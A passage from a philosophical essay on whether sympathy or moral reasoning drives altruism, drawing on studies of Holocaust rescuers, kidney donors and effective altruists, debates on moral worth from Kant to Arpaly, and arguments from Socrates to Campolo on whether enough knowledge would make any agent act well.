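| Norms of a group | 52% | A request from, or loyalty to, a church, family or resistance network |
| Principle | 11% | A conviction about justice or care that did not depend on a group |

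One Polish woman classed as empathic met a man who had escaped from the Majdanek camp. He knelt and begged her to help him, and she later asked the interviewer how anyone could have refused.

Only about one rescuer in nine first acted on principle, and some of their principles were about caring for people who suffer, so even these rescuers may have started with sympathy. The motives of the largest group are harder to interpret. A woman who hid a family because her pastor asked her to may have wanted his approval, or may have judged that a Christian ought to do it. The table also covers only each rescuer's first act of help. Hiding someone could last for years, and a person who took someone in out of pity might later have continued out of duty, or started out of duty and continued out of pity.

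The Oliners thought that rescuers differed from others mainly in extensivity, their term for a readiness to take on commitments and responsibilities towards many kinds of people. First Things' *Remembering the Rescuers* quotes their claim that this trait alone let them predict who was a rescuer in 70% of cases. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because rescuers made up well over half of the sample, so guessing "rescuer" every time would also have been right in most cases.

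In *The Hand of Compassion*, the political scientist Kristen Monroe (2004) presents long interviews with five rescuers and concludes that they acted because of how they saw themselves in relation to others. She doubts that reasoning or religion explained what rescuers did. They helped spontaneously and felt they had no choice, and many reported neither a surge of feeling nor any weighing of reasons. A review, also called *The Hand of Compassion* (2005), notes that for most of those she interviewed "it just seemed the right thing to do".

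That remark expresses a moral judgement, though they reached it without deliberating. People often act on settled convictions this way. An honest cashier, for example, does not consider whether to keep a customer's change. But a person can also feel unable to turn someone away because she could not bear to see herself as someone who would. Adam Smith gave much the same explanation of why a man would not sacrifice the people of China to save his finger. Monroe's interviews fit both explanations.

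Good motives were not enough. Fogelman points out in *The Rescuer Self* that the Nazis often rounded people up before bystanders had time to think. She also cites the psychologist Elizabeth Midlarsky's view that people take responsibility only if they believe they can make a difference, and says the Oliners' findings support it. Two neighbours might have had the same compassion and principles, but only the one who thought she could find a hiding place would have acted.

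### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

Kidney donors are easier to study because researchers can test them soon after the operation and compare them with similar people. In 2014 the psychologist Abigail Marsh and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger and 20 who had not. According to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a review of such research, the donors had a larger right amygdala, even after the researchers allowed for overall brain size. The amygdala helps people recognise and respond to fear. The donors also responded more strongly to frightened faces and less strongly to angry ones. People with psychopathy tend to have a smaller amygdala and a weaker response to emotional faces.

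In a later experiment, reported in *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (2019), donors and controls waited for pain and then felt it, and also watched a stranger do both. Donors' brain activity while they waited fearfully was more similar than controls' to their activity while they watched the stranger wait, both when they reacted spontaneously and when the researchers asked them to empathise. For the pain itself, donors differed from controls only when they reacted spontaneously. Donors may therefore differ from other people partly in how readily they empathise, as the psychopathic offenders in Harma Meffert's study did, and not only in how well they can.

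Questionnaire results are less consistent. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (2023) tested 554 people, including 347 unusual altruists. Among the altruists were organ donors and 27 people with a Carnegie Medal for risking their lives to save someone. According to Neuroscience News' *Mapping the Psyche of Extreme Altruists*, the altruists scored high on honesty and humility but did not report more empathy than others. But in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, 65 organ donors reported more empathic concern than controls. The first study covered a wider range of altruists, which may explain the difference.

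Donors might also hold different moral beliefs. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 kidney donors with 58 similar people. The donors gave slightly more weight to harm and care when judging right and wrong, by 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5. They gave no more weight to fairness, so they were probably not troubled by the unfairness of having two working kidneys when someone else had none. The researchers had also expected donors to differ in four basic values, including benevolence and the pursuit of power, but found no difference.

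The donors also agreed more than the controls with impartial beneficence, the view that people should promote everyone's welfare equally, even when this requires personal sacrifice. They averaged 4.60 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.98 for the controls. Donors might well endorse the scale's item that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it, since they had given one themselves, but the difference remained when the researchers left that item out. Donors were no more willing than controls to approve of harming one person to help several.

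Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, repeated much of the comparison with 65 organ donors. They again found a difference over impartial beneficence, but not over harm and care. The better-supported difference is therefore in a principle rather than in a general concern about suffering. Dolan (2022), in *New psychology research provides unique insight into the nature of extraordinary altruism*, reports that extraordinary altruists are also less likely to believe some people are irredeemably evil.

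These differences in belief are small compared with the difference in behaviour. Some of the controls almost certainly endorsed impartial beneficence as strongly as the average donor did, but they had not donated a kidney. Amormino and colleagues ask whether donors' moral views differ from other people's or whether donors are only more motivated to act on the same views. Donors rarely say that explicit moral reasoning contributed to the decision, and one called it "an instant no-brainer". The researchers suggest that donors' existing values prepare them to decide quickly. A principle could then influence a donor who never consciously applied it, but we would also expect a quick decision from someone who simply feels strongly for people in need.

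### Kravinsky's arithmetic

Zell Kravinsky gave an explicit argument for donating. He made about $45 million from property around Philadelphia and gave nearly all of it away. In 2003 he also gave a kidney to a stranger, although his wife objected. He had read that a donor had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying from the operation. He reasoned that if he kept his kidney and someone died for lack of it, he would be valuing his own life at 4,000 times theirs.

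This argument requires little concern for strangers, as the economists' formula for an altruist shows. In that formula, *a* is the weight she gives to other people's payoffs. The donor loses 1/4,000 of a life on average, and a recipient who would otherwise die gains a whole life. The altruist therefore gives if *a* is more than 1/4,000, where *a* = 1 would mean caring about a stranger as much as about herself. Pain, lost work and the chance that the patient would survive on dialysis all raise the required weight, but it remains small.

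The argument would not persuade someone whose *a* is zero, because he would see nothing wrong with valuing himself 4,000 times as highly as a stranger. Kravinsky evidently did see something wrong with it. A Humean will say that he already cared about strangers and that the arithmetic showed him how to act on that concern. An anti-Humean will say that he judged a stranger's life to be as valuable as his own, and that this judgement moved him.

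Kravinsky may also have wanted something for himself. He told Ian Parker, who profiled him in the *New Yorker* in 2004, that he aspired to an "ethical ecstasy" in which he would lose his "punishing ego". Someone who finds his self-interest a burden has an incentive to sacrifice it, even if his arithmetic is sound. Some other altruists also give utilitarian explanations, although *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* notes that others who make such sacrifices mention their religious faith.

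### Effective altruists

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to find out how their money or time can help others most. Peter Singer argued in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015) that effective altruists act more from reason than from empathy. They are more interested in how many lives a charity saves for a given sum than in the story of one person it saved.

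Schubert and the psychologist Lucius Caviola point out in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* that most research on altruism has been about how much people give, not how much good their gifts do. These seem to depend on different traits. Caviola and colleagues measured both traits in 259 Americans. One scale measured expansive altruism, the willingness to give up money or time for others, including distant strangers. The other measured effectiveness focus, or how strongly people thought that help should go where it does the most good. The table shows how each scale correlated with other answers and choices.

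| | Expansive altruism | Effectiveness focus |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Amount donated rather than kept in a giving task | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Would consider giving away 10% of income | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Thinks it wrong to donate ineffectively | 0.08 | 0.40 |

People who cared about effectiveness had firm views about where donations should go, but were hardly more likely to give. People who scored higher on expansive altruism tended to give more and to have more empathic concern. This seems to favour the view that reasoning directs a concern people already have. However, the scale for expansive altruism mixes desires with moral judgements. One item is about the sacrifices a person is willing to make for strangers, and another is about what people in wealthy countries should donate, so someone could score fairly high because of what she believes she ought to do.

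Committed effective altruists score high on both scales. The 119 effective altruists in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* said they gave away 15.6% of their income on average, compared with 10.5% for the organ donors and 3.7% for the controls. They did better than controls on reasoning problems and worse at recognising emotions in written statements, but their empathic concern was not significantly different. In *Who gives?* (2023), people who had pledged at least 10% of their income to charity enjoyed thinking more than a comparison group did and were better at recognising frightened faces. The results on empathy and compassion were inconclusive.

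Singer is therefore probably right that effective altruists stand out more for their reasoning than for their empathy. But they seem to have about as much concern for others as most people do, and that may be enough to motivate large donations once someone has worked out how much good the money can do.

Some of their values are hard to explain by sympathy alone. Law and colleagues, who studied the same participants, found that effective altruists expressed less moral concern for friends and family than controls did, and more for strangers and many animals. They were also nearly one standard deviation more willing to approve of harming a few people to benefit many. Impartial reasoning could have led them to these views, but people who already held them may have been more likely to join the movement.

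Agreement with a principle did not always predict people's choices. Participants chose 16 times between a more effective and a less effective charity, and the researchers made a real one-dollar donation based on one of the choices. Effective altruists who agreed more with impartial beneficence were no more likely to choose the more effective charity, but those with moral concern for a wider range of beings were. It is unclear whether this wider concern reflects a feeling or a belief, since the researchers measured it by asking how much moral concern each being deserves.

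### How well people know their own motives

Much of this evidence relies on people's own explanations. The Oliners interviewed rescuers some forty years after the war, when many had told their stories often and received honours for what they did. The comparison group had reason to emphasise how dangerous helping had been. Transplant centres screen donors and may reject people whose motives seem odd, so the donors researchers meet are not a random sample of those who offered. The effective altruists were volunteers from the movement's online groups.

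Sincere people can also be mistaken about why they acted. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and almost all denied that position had affected their choice. A rescuer who says she had no choice, or a donor who cites a probability, may likewise be giving the explanation that makes most sense to them. Effective altruists admire careful reasoning, so they may be more inclined to describe their giving as the result of it.

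None of the three groups shows that reasoning moved people who had no concern for others to begin with. The closest evidence comes from comparing effective altruists with one another. Those with less empathy did not give away a clearly smaller share of their income, but those who scored higher on reasoning gave away a smaller share. Something else, such as the movement's norm of giving 10%, may have determined how much they gave. If it was that norm, many of them would resemble the Oliners' largest group, the rescuers who followed the norms of a community. An exploratory analysis found that empathy was more closely linked to giving among the better reasoners. Someone with low empathy compared with other effective altruists could also still care a good deal about other people.

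## Which motive deserves more credit, and which is more dependable?

Most people admire someone who hid a refugee from the police, whether she did it out of pity or on principle. Philosophers who compare the two motives usually want to know which one gives an act moral worth, the credit an agent deserves for doing the right thing. A hospital choosing nurses might care more about which motive leads people to act rightly more often. These two questions can have different answers, as Kant's example of a grocer shows. The grocer charges everyone a fair price, but only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. In *Moral Worth* (2002), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly imagines a world in which an invisible hand ensures that pursuing profit always leads to right acts. The grocer would be perfectly dependable there but would still deserve no moral credit, because his reasons would have nothing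 to do with morality.

### Kant and Schiller

Kant denied moral worth to acts of sympathy because he thought sympathy leads to the right act only by luck. Vilhauer mentions an example from the Kant scholar Barbara Herman, in which an onlooker feels sorry for a man struggling to move something heavy and helps him, although the man is a thief and the load is his loot. The same feeling would have led her to help an honest man. Kant thought such a motive deserves praise and encouragement, but not esteem.

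In Herman's reconstruction of Kant, a moral motive must give the agent an interest in whether her act is right, so that she does not act rightly only by accident. She can still feel sympathy. Herman argued that duty can also limit what someone will do from other motives. An onlooker with this commitment might help the man because she felt sorry for him, but would put the load down as soon as she realised what it was.

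Schiller's verses satirizing Kant advise a man who enjoys serving his friends to try to despise them, and then do with aversion what duty demands. This misreads Kant, who never suggested that enjoying a good deed spoils it. A man who likes his friends might be just as ready to help them if he stopped liking them.

Schiller also had a serious objection, which Winegar, in *An Unfamiliar and Positive Law*, reconstructs from the essay *On Grace and Dignity* (1793). Schiller accepted most of Kant's ethics but complained that Kant made reason a tyrant over the feelings. Someone who has to subdue her inclinations to act well will look strained, and Schiller thought moral acts should also be graceful. He wanted people to be free to act directly on an inclination to do their duty. On Winegar's reading, Kant replied in a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* that the moral law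 does not feel tyrannical because people give it to themselves. Merely contemplating this fact arouses a feeling of the sublime, even in someone who has failed to obey the law, and as her moral feelings develop she takes increasing joy in acting well.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn, a boy in the American South, helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Like everyone he knows, Huck thinks this is stealing from Jim's owner, so he resolves to turn Jim in. When a perfect opportunity comes, he can't do it, and he decides that he is too weak to be good.

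In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), Jonathan Bennett saw Huck's struggle over whether to turn in Jim, who is escaping slavery, as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He pointed out that bad principles may be as hard to keep as good ones. On this reading, Huck is a soft-hearted boy who happens to do something good.

Arpaly reads the story differently. Huck and Jim share a language, superstitions and much the same ignorance, and on the raft Huck constantly sees evidence that Jim is a person like himself. He even apologises to Jim, which surprises him and was unthinkable in his society. If Huck's recognition that Jim is a person is what stops him from betraying Jim, he is acting for the reason that makes helping Jim right, although he does not know it. Arpaly concludes that people deserve moral credit for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right.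 Julia Markovits defends a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010).

Arpaly also argues that wanting to do right is not enough. She imagines an extremist, Ron, who believes that killing people is generally acceptable but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. Ron very much wants to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. His choice is right, but Tamara's ethnicity is not what would make killing her wrong. So Kant's complaint that sympathy leads to right action only by luck can also apply to a sense of duty.

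Arpaly distinguishes concern for someone's welfare from feeling, and does not claim that feelings deserve more credit than judgement. In a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Arpaly describes Ted, who believes drinking is immoral but buys a drink for a friend in crisis because he can see it will help her relax and talk. Ted's motive is concern for his friend's well-being, though he may feel quite calm at the time. A person can care about someone's welfare while tired, depressed or even asleep.

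### In defence of wanting to do right

In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016), Paulina Sliwa sides with Kant. She argues that an act has moral worth if and only if the agent does it out of concern for doing what is right and knows that it is right. The knowledge condition seems to exclude Ron. His belief that he should not kill Tamara is true, but it rests on a false principle, so it is doubtful that he knows it. Huck does not meet the condition either, because he believes he is doing wrong.

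Johnson King (2018), in *Trying to Act Rightly*, compares Huck Finn with Finn, the stormtrooper in *Star Wars* who frees a captured pilot and explains that it is the right thing to do. On Arpaly's view, Huck deserves credit, and the stormtrooper deserves none if only the rightness of the act moved him. Johnson King thinks the stormtrooper deserves credit and Huck does not. Both sides agree that an act has no moral worth if the agent does the right thing by accident. According to Johnson King, people do something of a certain kind by accident if they have no idea that their act is of that kind. Huck has no idea that helping Jim is right, so on this account he does the right thing by accident.

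In one of her examples, a woman promises to attend a friend's concert at a coffee shop and then forgets. She goes there because she wants coffee and the shop gives 80% of its profits to charity. Her motive is good, but she keeps her promise by accident. Arpaly can agree, since the promise, not the shop's donations, obliged the woman to go. Huck's case is different if Jim's humanity both moved Huck to act and made the act right.

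Johnson King's general principle is also open to doubt. A small child who has never heard of grammar usually speaks grammatically, and not by accident, because she has learned to respond to the patterns that make a sentence grammatical. Huck may similarly respond to what makes an act right without thinking that it is right. Johnson King could answer that the child does not deserve credit for *trying* to speak grammatically, but then the dispute is about whether moral credit requires trying.

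Johnson King's reply to another common objection is stronger. Critics say that people who want to do right will do terrible things if they have false moral beliefs. She points out that someone who cares directly about fairness can be just as wrong about what is fair. Critics often compare a well-informed person who cares about fairness with a misinformed person who cares about doing right, so the two differ in knowledge as well as motive. If both are well informed, she sees little reason to rank one above the other.

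### Can both motives earn credit?

Arpaly argues that the two motives cannot both earn moral worth. She compares Diana, who cares about doing right as such, with Deirdre, who cares about the things that make acts right, such as people's welfare and autonomy. Both behave well until a clever teacher convinces them that morality requires something terrible. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre refuses, even if she has to say that she no longer cares about morality.

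Arpaly compares moral ignorance with ignorance of facts. Eve is not to blame if she gives Sasha poison that she honestly believes is a vitamin pill, and she deserves no credit if she gives him vitamins that she believes are poison. Arpaly thinks that if moral ignorance excuses people who do wrong believing it is right, it must also deny credit to people who do right believing it is wrong.

She then supposes that concern for doing right earns moral worth. She argues that such a motive cannot lead someone to do a blameworthy act unless the person has deceived herself or been careless in forming her beliefs. But people with honest false beliefs do wrong out of this concern, so their honest belief that they are doing right must excuse them. By the parallel with Eve, an honest belief that one is doing *wrong* must remove credit for a right act. Huck would then deserve no credit. If he does deserve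 it, concern for doing right cannot be what earns it.

| Case | If concern for doing right earns credit | If responding to what makes the act right earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Huck helps Jim and believes it is wrong | No credit | Credit |
| The stormtrooper frees the pilot only because it is right | Credit | No credit |
| Ron spares Tamara because she is Jewish | Credit, unless he must also know that his act is right | No credit |
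| A Nazi kills because he honestly believes he ought to | Excused, on Arpaly's argument | Not excused |

Sliwa may be able to avoid the last verdict in the middle column. On her account, concern for doing right earns credit only together with knowledge of what is right, which the Nazi lacks. Her account therefore need not imply that his concern excuses him.

Other philosophers doubt that either side has explained what makes a right act non-accidental. Markovits imagines a dog-lover who rescues strangers at great risk, but who would have left them if his dog had needed him. It seems unfair to give him less credit because of something that did not happen. Yet if a small change would have stopped him, he seems to have done right partly by luck. Isserow (2019) argues in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident* that neither Kantians nor their rivals can accommodate both reactions. Cunningham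 objects in *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons* that views like Arpaly's give credit to people who make serious moral mistakes, and that the Kantian view is too restrictive.

### Is it a fetish to want to do right?

Michael Smith went further than Arpaly and argued that there is something wrong with people whose basic moral motive is to do whatever is right. This is part of his case against externalism, the view that sincere moral judgements need not motivate. In his example, you intend to vote for the libertarian party because you think it is right, and a friend convinces you that you ought to vote for the social democrats. If you are a good and strong-willed person, you will now want to vote for them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, his argument has four steps:

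1. A good person's motives reliably change when her moral judgements change.
2. An internalist can say that the new judgement itself gives her a new desire. An externalist has to explain the change by something the good person already wanted.
3. That can't be any of her particular political aims, because the argument has just changed those. It must be a desire to do whatever is right.
4. On this account, she wants to help people only because helping is right. But good people care about justice, equality and their loved ones for their own sake, and caring only about doing right is "a fetish or moral vice".

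Sigrún Svavarsdóttir rejects the move from the third step to the fourth. She agrees that good people want to be moral, but this desire need not be their only concern, and they need not even think of it when a friend needs comforting. It helps them go from judging that they should do something to wanting to do it. The new desire may then become independent of the desire to be moral. A man might start visiting an elderly neighbour because he thinks he should, and after a year go because he likes her. David Copp suggests that good people may simply be disposed to want whatever they judge right, without a separate desire to do right that gives rise to their other desires.

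Hallvard Lillehammer (1997) argued that a good person sometimes needs a concern for doing right. In one of his cases, a father learns that his son is a murderer and judges that he ought to tell the police, although the son will be executed. We would hardly expect a good father to want this for its own sake. If a desire to do right leads him to report his son, that desire seems to be to his credit. In another case, a woman who no longer feels anything for her husband avoids hurting him because it would be wrong. Arpaly objects that a person can still care about her husband's feelings at a moment when she has no sympathy for him. This is a fair point if the lack of sympathy is a passing mood, but it does not address the father's case.

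Deirdre's case also casts doubt on Smith's first step. She is a good person by Arpaly's standards, but her motives do not follow her judgement when a clever teacher misleads her. Diana's motives do follow hers, and she has the supposed fetish. If motives that track judgement are a mark of a good person, it is hard to see why the desire that makes them do so should be a vice.

### A visit out of duty

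Michael Stocker's example of a hospital visitor (1976) makes Smith's charge more persuasive. You are recovering from a long illness, bored and lonely, and a visitor comes to see you. When you thank him warmly, he replies that he only came because it was his duty, and you gradually realise that he is not being modest. Most people would feel disappointed, although he has done nothing wrong.

Bernard Williams describes a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some moral philosophers would want him to think both that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams called this "one thought too many", and the man's wife might reasonably have hoped that the first thought was enough to motivate him.

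Both examples are uncomfortable because a friend or a wife expects affection. They are weaker evidence that concern for doing right is a fault in someone who also feels that affection. Herman treats duty as a limit, so the husband may save his wife simply because he loves her, as long as he would not push other people off a lifeboat to do it. Nobody minds a rescuer thinking about duty when the person in the water is a stranger.

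The visitor may also have failed at what he set out to do. Paytas (2015), in *Rational Beings with Emotional Needs*, argues that people need emotional connection, especially when they are grieving or lonely, so a helper without sympathy often cannot relieve their suffering. This gives Kantians a reason to cultivate sympathy even if they don't need it to motivate them. Sympathy matters less when money or physical help is enough. In an example that Paytas adapts from the Kant scholar Marcia Baron, a man with no sympathy for his ailing neighbour sees her carrying her laundry and realises that he has passed up too many chances to help. He offers to do the laundry for her, and her clothes will be as clean as if he had felt sympathy.

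### How each motive goes wrong

Sympathy is undependable mainly because it is uneven, as Batson's waiting-list experiment with Sheri showed. It can also run out. By the end of her shift, a nurse may feel little for anybody, but if she judges that every patient matters, she still has a reason to be careful with the last one.

Moral judgement is dependable to the extent that a person judges correctly and does what she judges right. Batson's coin experiments suggest that people often fail to do what they judge right and find excuses for it. Arpaly compares such people to the many who think they should go to the gym and hardly ever do. The wish to be good can also be short-lived. Flaubert's Madame Bovary sews clothes for the poor after her first affair ends, but as Arpaly observes, she loses interest when her next lover appears.

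A person who reliably acts on her moral judgements will also act on the mistaken ones. Such mistakes can come from self-deception, as when a slave owner finds it profitable to believe that slavery is right. But some seem honest. Kant thought it wrong to sell one's hair and believed that women should obey their husbands. Arpaly argues that a person can hold such a view all his life simply because everyone around him does. Intelligent people can make such mistakes too, just as they make honest mistakes about logic and probability.

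Heinrich Himmler's speech to SS generals in October 1943 is a notorious appeal to duty against pity. He spoke openly about the murder of the Jews and praised his men for having stood among the corpses and remained "decent". Bennett contrasted him with Huck. Both had a bad morality that conflicted with their sympathies, but only Huck gave in to sympathy. If Himmler was sincere, a stronger sense of duty made him worse.

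He may have been insincere, or he may have deceived himself into believing what he said. Arpaly thinks it likely that many Nazis came to their beliefs through anger, pride or fear. Most had grown up with other moral views and knew people who still held them. Talk of duty may therefore have hidden motives that had little to do with morality. But it still let the generals treat their own revulsion as a weakness, which an appeal to sympathy could not have done so easily.

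Bennett advised people to test their principles against their sympathies and be willing to revise the principles, but he didn't think they should always follow their sympathies. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of a doctor should still let the doctor treat the child, however sorry she feels. Using both principles and sympathies could help people avoid more wrong acts. If a woman's principles fail to rule out a wrong act one time in ten, and her sympathies fail to make her recoil from it one time in five, both will fail together only one time in fifty, provided the failures are unrelated. The benefit shrinks if the same influence corrupts both, as when propaganda teaches people that a group is dangerous and also makes its members seem less than human. Another drawback is that someone who stops whenever an act conflicts with either her principles or her sympathies will sometimes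 refuse to let the doctor near the child.

### Sympathy as a substitute for reason

In his later work, Kant gave sympathy a practical role. Paytas quotes a passage from *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798) in which Kant says nature gave people compassion, a "temporary surrogate of reason", to guide them until reason is strong enough to do so. Kant also remarks that sympathy can do what the thought of duty might not. Together, these passages suggest that people should cultivate sympathy because they can't count on duty to move them.

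Baron objects that this reading conflicts with the rest of Kant's ethics. A person who looks for extra motives to do what she already knows is obligatory seems to admit that the obligation is not a sufficient reason. Kant also described needing any incentive besides the moral law as impurity. Paytas replies that a person can prepare for her own future weakness without denying that she ought to be stronger. Similarly, someone who leaves her car at home before going to a bar does not deny that she could refuse to drive drunk.

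Paytas objects instead that the reading implies people need sympathy less as they become more virtuous, while most of us think that even the best person would be missing something without it. Kant seems at least partly willing to accept the implication, since he wrote in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that right-thinking people find sympathy burdensome when it comes before any thought of duty. But he also held that no human being becomes fully virtuous in this life, so people would need the temporary surrogate all their lives.

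## Would enough knowledge make any agent act well?

Kant remarked that compassion stands in for reason until reason is strong enough, which suggests that an agent with enough understanding could do without compassion. Several philosophers have gone further, arguing that anyone who fully understood what is good would do it, and that wrongdoers are therefore always ignorant of something. If this is true of minds in general, any mind that could learn would not need a drive to do good.

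### Socrates, Aristotle and Wang Yangming

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody willingly pursues what they believe is bad. Most people think that someone can know what is best and do something else because pleasure overcomes them. Socrates asks how this could happen if, as most people also think, pleasure is what makes things good. A man who drinks too much tonight gains a small pleasure but loses greater ones tomorrow. Socrates concludes that he must have misjudged their sizes, because pleasures look bigger when they are close, as objects do. Knowing how to measure them correctly would prevent the mistake.

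This argument is about prudence, since the drinker harms himself. To extend it to morality, Socrates also needs the claim he defends in the *Gorgias* that people who treat others unjustly are worse off than their victims. A tyrant who rejects that claim could measure his own pleasures perfectly and still rob his neighbours.

Aristotle objected in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates's view plainly conflicts with how people seem to behave. They often show weakness of will, doing one thing while knowing that another would be better. But he partly conceded Socrates's point by explaining that a person overcome by an appetite may have knowledge without using it, like someone who is asleep or drunk. Such a person can still say the right words, as a drunk can recite Empedocles. Aristotle also thought that lectures on ethics benefit only people with a good upbringing, who already take some pleasure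 in acting well.

The Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) held that knowledge and action are one. When a student objected that many people know they should honour their parents but fail to do so, Wang replied that such people "simply do not yet know". He compared moral knowledge to smelling a bad odour. People dislike the odour as soon as they smell it, without having to decide to, and a man with a blocked nose can't smell it and so doesn't dislike it. He also said that a person has to feel pain to know what it is.

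Wang can explain away Aristotle's examples only by making action part of the test for knowledge. If a person's failure to act is the only evidence of her ignorance, no case could count against his claim. His claim was also about human beings, who he believed are all born with a capacity to know right from wrong, though selfish desires can obscure it.

### Campolo's argument

Michele Campolo, an independent researcher who works on how to make AI systems act well, argues that for any conscious agent, human or not, there is some knowledge that would make it act morally, though this knowledge may differ between agents. A conscious agent, in his sense, has experiences and can distinguish what it does from what happens to it, as people can tell the difference between raising an arm and having someone else lift it. He also assumes that its experiences have valence, meaning that some feel good and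 others feel bad. He uses "knowledge" to mean whatever an agent gets from experience and from reasoning about it, including what it is like to feel something.

Campolo has two criteria for acting morally. One is about conduct. The agent must take others' experiences into account, favour good experiences over bad ones, and be fairly impartial about who has them. He does not intend this to be demanding, and mostly it rules out what almost everyone would recognise as very bad, such as killing many people for entertainment. The other criterion is about the source of the conduct, which must agree with what the agent's own reasoning recognises as worth doing. He gives three examples:

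- Lucky is a conscious robot that acts at random. By pure coincidence it has behaved well so far, but its conduct has nothing to do with what it thinks is good.
- Alice is four, and her strict parents get very upset when she misbehaves. She behaves well because she can't bear to see them upset, not because she has worked out what matters.
- Peter takes a university course on ethics and decides to become a lifeguard who saves children from shallow ponds. He has reached his own view of what matters and acts on it, so he meets both criteria.

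The argument follows an agent as it learns:

1. Good and bad feelings make the agent repeat some actions and avoid others. True beliefs usually help it to get what feels good, so it learns to use reliable ways of finding things out and to act on what it discovers.
2. It notices how feelings affect it. Intense suffering captures its attention, stays in its memory and seems worth preventing.
3. It learns that other beings have feelings too.
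4. It concludes that intense suffering matters whoever feels it, and acts accordingly.

Campolo calls an agent rational if it distinguishes reliable from unreliable ways of learning and then acts on what it reliably learns. His example is a caveman, Argh, who throws two stones against his cave wall to see which is harder and keeps the harder one to make a tool. If he got distracted and kept the softer one, he would be acting irrationally.

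### Two buttons

Campolo supports the last step with a thought experiment. Suppose you learn you are about to suffer terribly unless you push a button. You can think for as long as you like, without fear, and you know you would not later consider the suffering worthwhile. Almost everyone would push the button. Now suppose a stranger will suffer instead. If you do nothing, you will feel no guilt, empathy or sadistic pleasure, and nobody will ever punish you. Campolo hopes you would push this button too.

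Nobody is suffering yet in either case, so you decide by reasoning about pain rather than reacting to it. He thinks this reasoning is much the same in both cases. If so, a rational machine could in principle reason the same way, though he admits that the experiment doesn't prove this.

One problem is that readers who set their feelings aside still have the concerns they built up over a lifetime. A reader may have what Lewis called a cold desire that strangers should not suffer, which would explain why she pushes the button even though she expects to feel nothing either way.

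Pushing the button also requires no sacrifice. In the economists' formula, an altruist would push such a button if *a*, the weight she gives to other people's gains, were above zero. If pushing it caused her 1 unit of suffering and spared the stranger 10, she would push only if *a* were more than 1/10, and if it caused her 9 units, only if *a* were more than 9/10. The experiment therefore shows at most that readers give strangers some weight. Campolo makes the stronger claim that a knowledgeable agent would put acting morally before everything else, although his loose criterion for moral conduct would seldom require a great sacrifice.

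### Acting on what is useful

Argh acts on his conclusions about stones because he has been rewarded for doing so. He wants a tool, the harder stone is better for making one, and he has done well in the past by choosing what was better for his purposes. But the conclusion that it would be better if a stranger did not suffer is not about his purposes. Unless someone has rewarded him for acting on such conclusions, he has had no comparable training in doing so.

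Campolo says that agents learn to act rationally as long as this does not directly interfere with reward or with other things they have incentives to do. Helping a stranger at one's own expense often does interfere, so his account of learning does not cover many of the cases in which acting morally is hard.

Campolo could answer that skills spread beyond the tasks for which an agent learned them. Children who learn to count sweets can later count planets, though nobody rewards them for it. An agent that has learned to ask which stone is better might come to ask which life is better, and act on the answer out of the same habit. This may well happen in people, but whether it would happen in every conscious agent is an empirical question, and the answer could depend on how the agent learned. He expects an agent that starts out with rewards for altruism to reach moral conduct more easily than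 one that starts out with rewards for selfishness, which might need more time, more experience or outside guidance.

### Sidgwick's egoist

An agent may know that other people suffer and conclude only that their suffering matters to *them*. Henry Sidgwick considered such an agent in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). An egoist who says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe has to accept that anyone else's equal happiness is just as important from that point of view. But Sidgwick could find no argument that would move an egoist who says only that his own happiness is the ultimate end for him. This egoist can accept every fact about what others feel.

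Sidgwick thought the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that this makes it reasonable for people to have special concern for their own lives. He found impartial benevolence just as reasonable. To his regret, he could not show that either was more rational when they conflict.

Campolo replies that an egoist who plans ahead already acts for the sake of experiences he is not having. His future self is somewhat distant from him, so acting for other people, who are also distant, should not seem completely alien. Nagel compared prudence with altruism in much the same way. Sidgwick had likewise noticed that if we may ask why anyone should give up his own happiness for someone else's, we may also ask why he should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. But this only shows that egoism needs a defence, and the egoist can defend it by pointing out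 that he will feel his own future pain but never a stranger's.

An agent that learns from its own pleasures and pains would also learn this difference. If it neglects its future, it eventually feels the pain and learns to plan better, but it doesn't feel the pain of a stranger it neglects. The kind of learning that Campolo's argument starts from would therefore tend to produce prudence long before it produced impartiality.

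In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer tried to resolve Sidgwick's deadlock. Natural selection would have made people think it reasonable to favour themselves and their kin, whether or not it is, but it would not have made them believe in impartial concern for strangers. They argue that this belief is therefore more likely to come from reason. However, natural selection also explains why pain seems so bad, so an egoist could cast doubt on the moral view in the same way. Even someone who accepts the argument may only lose confidence that his selfishness is reasonable, and can still go on being selfish.

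### Betting that something matters

A knowledgeable agent might also conclude that nothing matters. Campolo answers this with a wager resembling Pascal's argument for believing in God. Suppose an agent finds nihilism very convincing but gives a small probability to the view that suffering matters, and can spare strangers 100 units of suffering. Doing so is well worth it if suffering matters, and there is no reason for or against it if nothing matters. The agent should therefore spare them, however improbable it thinks the moral view is.

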